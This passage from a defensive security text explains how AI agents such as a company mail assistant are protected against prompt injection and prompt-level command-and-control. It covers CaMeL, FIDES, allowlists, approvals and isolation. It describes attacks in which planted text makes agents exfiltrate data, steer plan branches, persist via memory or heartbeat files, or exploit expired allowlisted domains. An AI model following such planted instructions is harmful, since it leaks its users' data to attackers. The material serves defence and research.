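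In an ordinary agent, the model reads both the accountant's request and the email before choosing the next action, so the email can influence that choice. Information-flow control prevents this with rules, enforced outside the model, on where data from each source may go and what it may influence. The rules depend on where a text came from and whether its author may give orders (its provenance), so they can be applied without interpreting the text.

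### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits an agent's work between two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a system built on CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together. The accountant's request would go through these steps:

1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that reads three emails, gets a summary of them and sends it to the bookkeeper.
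2. The interpreter runs the program and stores the emails in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
4. The interpreter tags each value to record where it came from and who may read it. Values computed from it inherit the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies, then runs or refuses the call.

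The attacker's instruction may well fool the quarantined model, but it can only corrupt the summary, because no line of the program opens the supplier list. The protection would be the same if the attacker had written the instruction in Kurdish or reduced it to four bits.

With some requests, more of the details come from the emails. If the accountant asks the agent to send each correspondent the file they want, the program has to include sending files, and the emails supply the file names and addresses. The attacker can then ask for the supplier list. The policies matter for requests like this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that stops an agent from emailing private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

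### How FIDES labels data

Microsoft's system, FIDES, plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain that it gives data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's request | Yes | Anyone |
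| An invoice email | No | The accountant and the supplier |
| Payment records | Yes | The accountant and the bookkeeper |
| A summary of the email and the records | No | The accountant |

Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Only people who may read every source may read the result, so the summary's readers are:

{accountant, supplier} ∩ {accountant, bookkeeper} = {accountant}

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data determined it. It allows a message only if every recipient may read the contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a tool that sends data needs to pass only one of these tests. In that version, the agent may send the summary to the bookkeeper, who is not one of the summary's listed readers,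 because the accountant chose the recipient. An emailed instruction to send the supplier list to an outsider fails both tests.

FIDES normally hides untrusted text from its planner, which receives only the name of a variable. The planner can open the variable, but the system then treats its later decisions as untrusted. It is less risky for the planner to have a quarantined model answer a fixed question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy may let it influence an action that a full sentence would not be allowed to influence.

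### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that Liu used to test detectors. With GPT-4o as the model, they got these results:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
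| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks. The average completion rate across the four groups fell from 84% to 42% with label checks alone and to 50% with FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with label checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

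The zeros partly reflect how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. However, a cautious company might want to block some of the lost tasks, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants an agent to do.

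In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with two models. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed the task in 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each. Attacks succeeded in five of 622 runs without the checks and in none of 588 with them. The fixed plan therefore stopped most of the attacks in this test, and the policy checks stopped the remaining few but nearly halved the number of completed runs. In about two-thirds of the task and attack pairings, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain.

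Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL marks a value as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, which reveals just as much. Their system closes this gap and comes with machine-checked proofs. An agent built on it completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models.

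### Separating the reader from the actor

MITRE's OpenClaw investigation criticises using one agent both to read untrusted input and to take high-privilege actions. The accountant's company could instead have one agent read the mail and another send files. This helps only if the reading agent can't pass the attacker's words to the sending agent as instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A planted instruction in the applicant database made the system email the data to an outsider as well. Every agent followed its own rules, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the sending agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user.

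The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, with 949 attacked runs each, the attacks' average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The true rate for any one model with multi-CaMeL could still plausibly be as high as 0.4%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so these attacks are a weak test of the newest models.

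In a separate test on professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. This kind of protection may therefore reduce completion rates less as models improve, but the tests included no policies on where data could go, and adding some would probably reduce the rates further.

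### What a hostile email can still change

Even when the plan is fixed, an attacker can supply false values for it to use. The attacker's email can still put false figures in the summary for the bookkeeper. If the accountant asks the agent to pay an invoice using the bank details in the email, the attacker can supply their own account number. In both successful attacks on the system that Garby and colleagues built, the task was to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Refusing to use untrusted details would have blocked these attacks, but it would also have prevented the agent from doing the task.

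Hostile text can also influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that click on things on a screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so its plans need many branches. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could trigger the branch for closing such notices, and the agent would click through to the attacker's site. The design retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

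Branch steering could provide a limited form of C2. Suppose the mail agent runs the same plan every morning, and the plan sends an urgent invoice to the manager and any other invoice to the bookkeeper. An attacker could choose the recipient each day by changing one word in an email. That would be a repeatable channel, but it could only trigger actions the company had already approved, so the company can limit the damage by checking what the worst branch would do.

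### Protecting memory and standing instructions

CaMeL and FIDES both depend on the planner's input being trustworthy. Costa and colleagues assume that an agent's configuration and system messages are trusted, but an OpenClaw agent can edit parts of its own. If an attacker gets an order into the heartbeat file and the software labels that file as trusted, the planner will turn the order into a plan. Brodt and colleagues describe a related way around fixed plans, in which planted text stays in the conversation and takes effect during a later request.

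They also review 21 classes of defence and count three that apply to C2. However, they introduce every class as a defence against some other stage, and the only one they link to C2 in their discussion is a filter for prompt injection. They rate such filters as unobtrusive and easy to deploy, but say that they need constant updating and only reduce the risk. They rate CaMeL's class as preventive, but hard to deploy and damaging to functionality.

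Their definition of C2 suggests another approach. If prompt-level C2 needs persistence, then a defence against persistence is also a defence against C2, and it does not have to recognise any later order. MITRE lists several measures that could help:

| Weakness in OpenClaw | Mitigations that MITRE lists |
|---|---|
| Memory stores web pages, user commands and the output of add-ons identically, with no trust level or expiry | Hardening memory, separating the agent's components, restricting permissions, logging |
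| The agent can send data out without approval, even when old, untrusted memory influenced the decision | Human approval, restricting the use of tools on untrusted data |
| Text that reaches the agent can switch off its security features | Still under investigation in February 2026 |

The last row is a serious omission because several of the OpenClaw attacks worked by changing the agent's settings or standing instructions.

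A source label would let the mail agent remember what a stranger's email said without treating it as an instruction. Any copy or summary of the email has to keep the label. Otherwise the agent could summarise the email in a new note, and the attacker's order would appear to be the agent's own idea.

Expiry dates are weaker protection by themselves. If the agent deletes notes after a week, a planted note that takes effect at every heartbeat can still cause this many check-ins:

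48 × 7 = 336

One of those check-ins could also tell the agent to save a fresh copy of a note, so copies should keep the original expiry date. Brodt and colleagues list the more drastic option of regularly resetting the agent's whole environment. This removes the attacker's foothold but also much of what makes a long-running assistant useful.

Requiring approval for changes to standing instructions is more practical than requiring it for new memory notes, because such changes are much rarer. The agent's account should not have permission to write to the heartbeat file or create scheduled tasks, so that a hijacked agent can't skip approval. The approver needs to see the new line and its source, because a request to "update the schedule" doesn't show what would change.

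### Destination allowlists

A company can also limit an agent to the few services it needs and let it send files only to approved addresses. The mail agent then can't open the attacker's web page or send the supplier list to an unapproved destination. The attacker's instructions can still arrive by email, because the agent has to read invoices from strangers.

Restricting an agent to approved destinations fails if the attacker can read messages at one of them. ZombAI fetched its instructions from GitHub, and Darktrace's test moved a stolen file through Anthropic's own API. A list of domain names can't distinguish the company's account on such a service from the attacker's. A gateway that adds the company's own key to each request can make that distinction, but it would not have stopped Darktrace's test if the stolen keys belonged to the company.

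An allowlist that works as designed can also fail when an approved domain changes hands, because it checks the domain's name and not its current owner. In ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, an attacker could plant instructions through a web form meant for sales enquiries. Brodt and colleagues report that an expired domain on the allowlist was on sale for $5, and that its buyer could receive customer data from the agent.

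FIDES's lists of permitted readers could fail in the same way if they identify people by email address. If the bookkeeper works for an outside firm whose domain expires, the next owner of the domain can receive the bookkeeper's mail. Each entry therefore needs a responsible person at the company and a date for checking that the destination still belongs to the right organisation.

### Human approval

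Many agents ask a person for approval before taking consequential actions. If they ask too often, people approve requests without reading them, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the agent needs to ask only when an action fails a policy check. Kolluri and colleagues found that basic label checks reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, takes the policies into account when planning and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. Without human help, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

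PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. This saves time but makes a mistake more serious, because a person who overlooks a hostile line in the list endorses that too. An endorsement should apply only to the text the person read. If it applied to a web address, the attacker could change the page after the endorsement.

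Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed a person would approve each necessary action. Their results therefore show how much less often the agent would interrupt someone, but not how often that person would notice an attack. In the accountant's case, a useful approval request would name the supplier list, the outside address and the email the instruction came from.

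### Isolation with a reviewed way out

The strictest arrangement gives the agent no direct connection to the outside world. The mail agent could read copies of incoming emails inside an isolated system and put its summaries in an outgoing folder. A separate program, or a person, would check each file and its destination before sending it. The attacker could still email orders to the agent, but would receive only answers that passed the review.

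If the agent can write free text, the review has the same weaknesses as any other filter. A fixed form with a supplier's name, an amount and a due date leaves less room for hidden data than a free-form summary, though Lampson's example of information hidden in a bill still applies. Isolation also suits some jobs much better than others. An agent that summarises invoices overnight can wait for a reviewer, but one that answers customers probably can't.

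*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines hidden instructions that lie dormant across many agents until a later message activates them. Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack of this kind. The paper identifies four controls as the most reliable: checks on an agent's powers that operate independently of the agent, protected means of recovery, provenance for stored data, and isolation that stops compromised agents from spreading instructions to others.

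An invented example in the paper shows how much isolation could matter. Two kinds of agent pass hostile instructions to each other, and the average growth factor is 1.092 per round, so the number of compromised agents slowly increases. With isolation and limits on persistence, the factor falls to 0.381 and the spread dies out. After ten rounds, the first factor would multiply the number of compromised agents by about 2.4:

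1.092¹⁰ ≈ 2.4

### Who can cut the channel

If these controls fail, someone has to shut down the channel, and the company can't always do this itself:

| What needs to stop | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent and its schedule on the company's machines | The company |
| The agent's access to the mailbox and files | The company |
| Stolen copies of the company's API keys | The company, by replacing the keys, or the AI provider |
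| Planted notes in the provider's cloud | The company if the provider lets it view and delete them, otherwise only the provider |
| The attacker's own account with an AI service | Only the provider, as when OpenAI disabled SesameOp's key |
| Anonymous use of a public AI assistant as a relay | Nobody can revoke an account, but the provider can restrict the service and the company can block it |

Blocking an AI assistant's website is reasonable on a server that does not need it. On an office network, the block would also cut off every employee who uses the assistant for work, so the company may have to wait for the provider to act.

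An off switch should work from outside the agent, for example by disabling its account and stopping its processes. If the agent were only sent a message telling it to stop, it might follow the attacker's instructions instead. Switching off the agent does not remove an implant it has already installed, or a scheduled task that will restart the agent.

If the company replaces the agent's passwords and keys while a planted note is still active, the agent can hand over the new ones at its next heartbeat, within 30 minutes. It is safer to first stop the agent, save a copy of its memory and settings as evidence, and remove the planted instructions and scheduled tasks, then issue new credentials. Matsuoka warns that restoring a system can bring back the dormant instructions, so the company also needs to check that its backup predates the attacker's note. It should store that backup where the agent's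 credentials don't give access to it.
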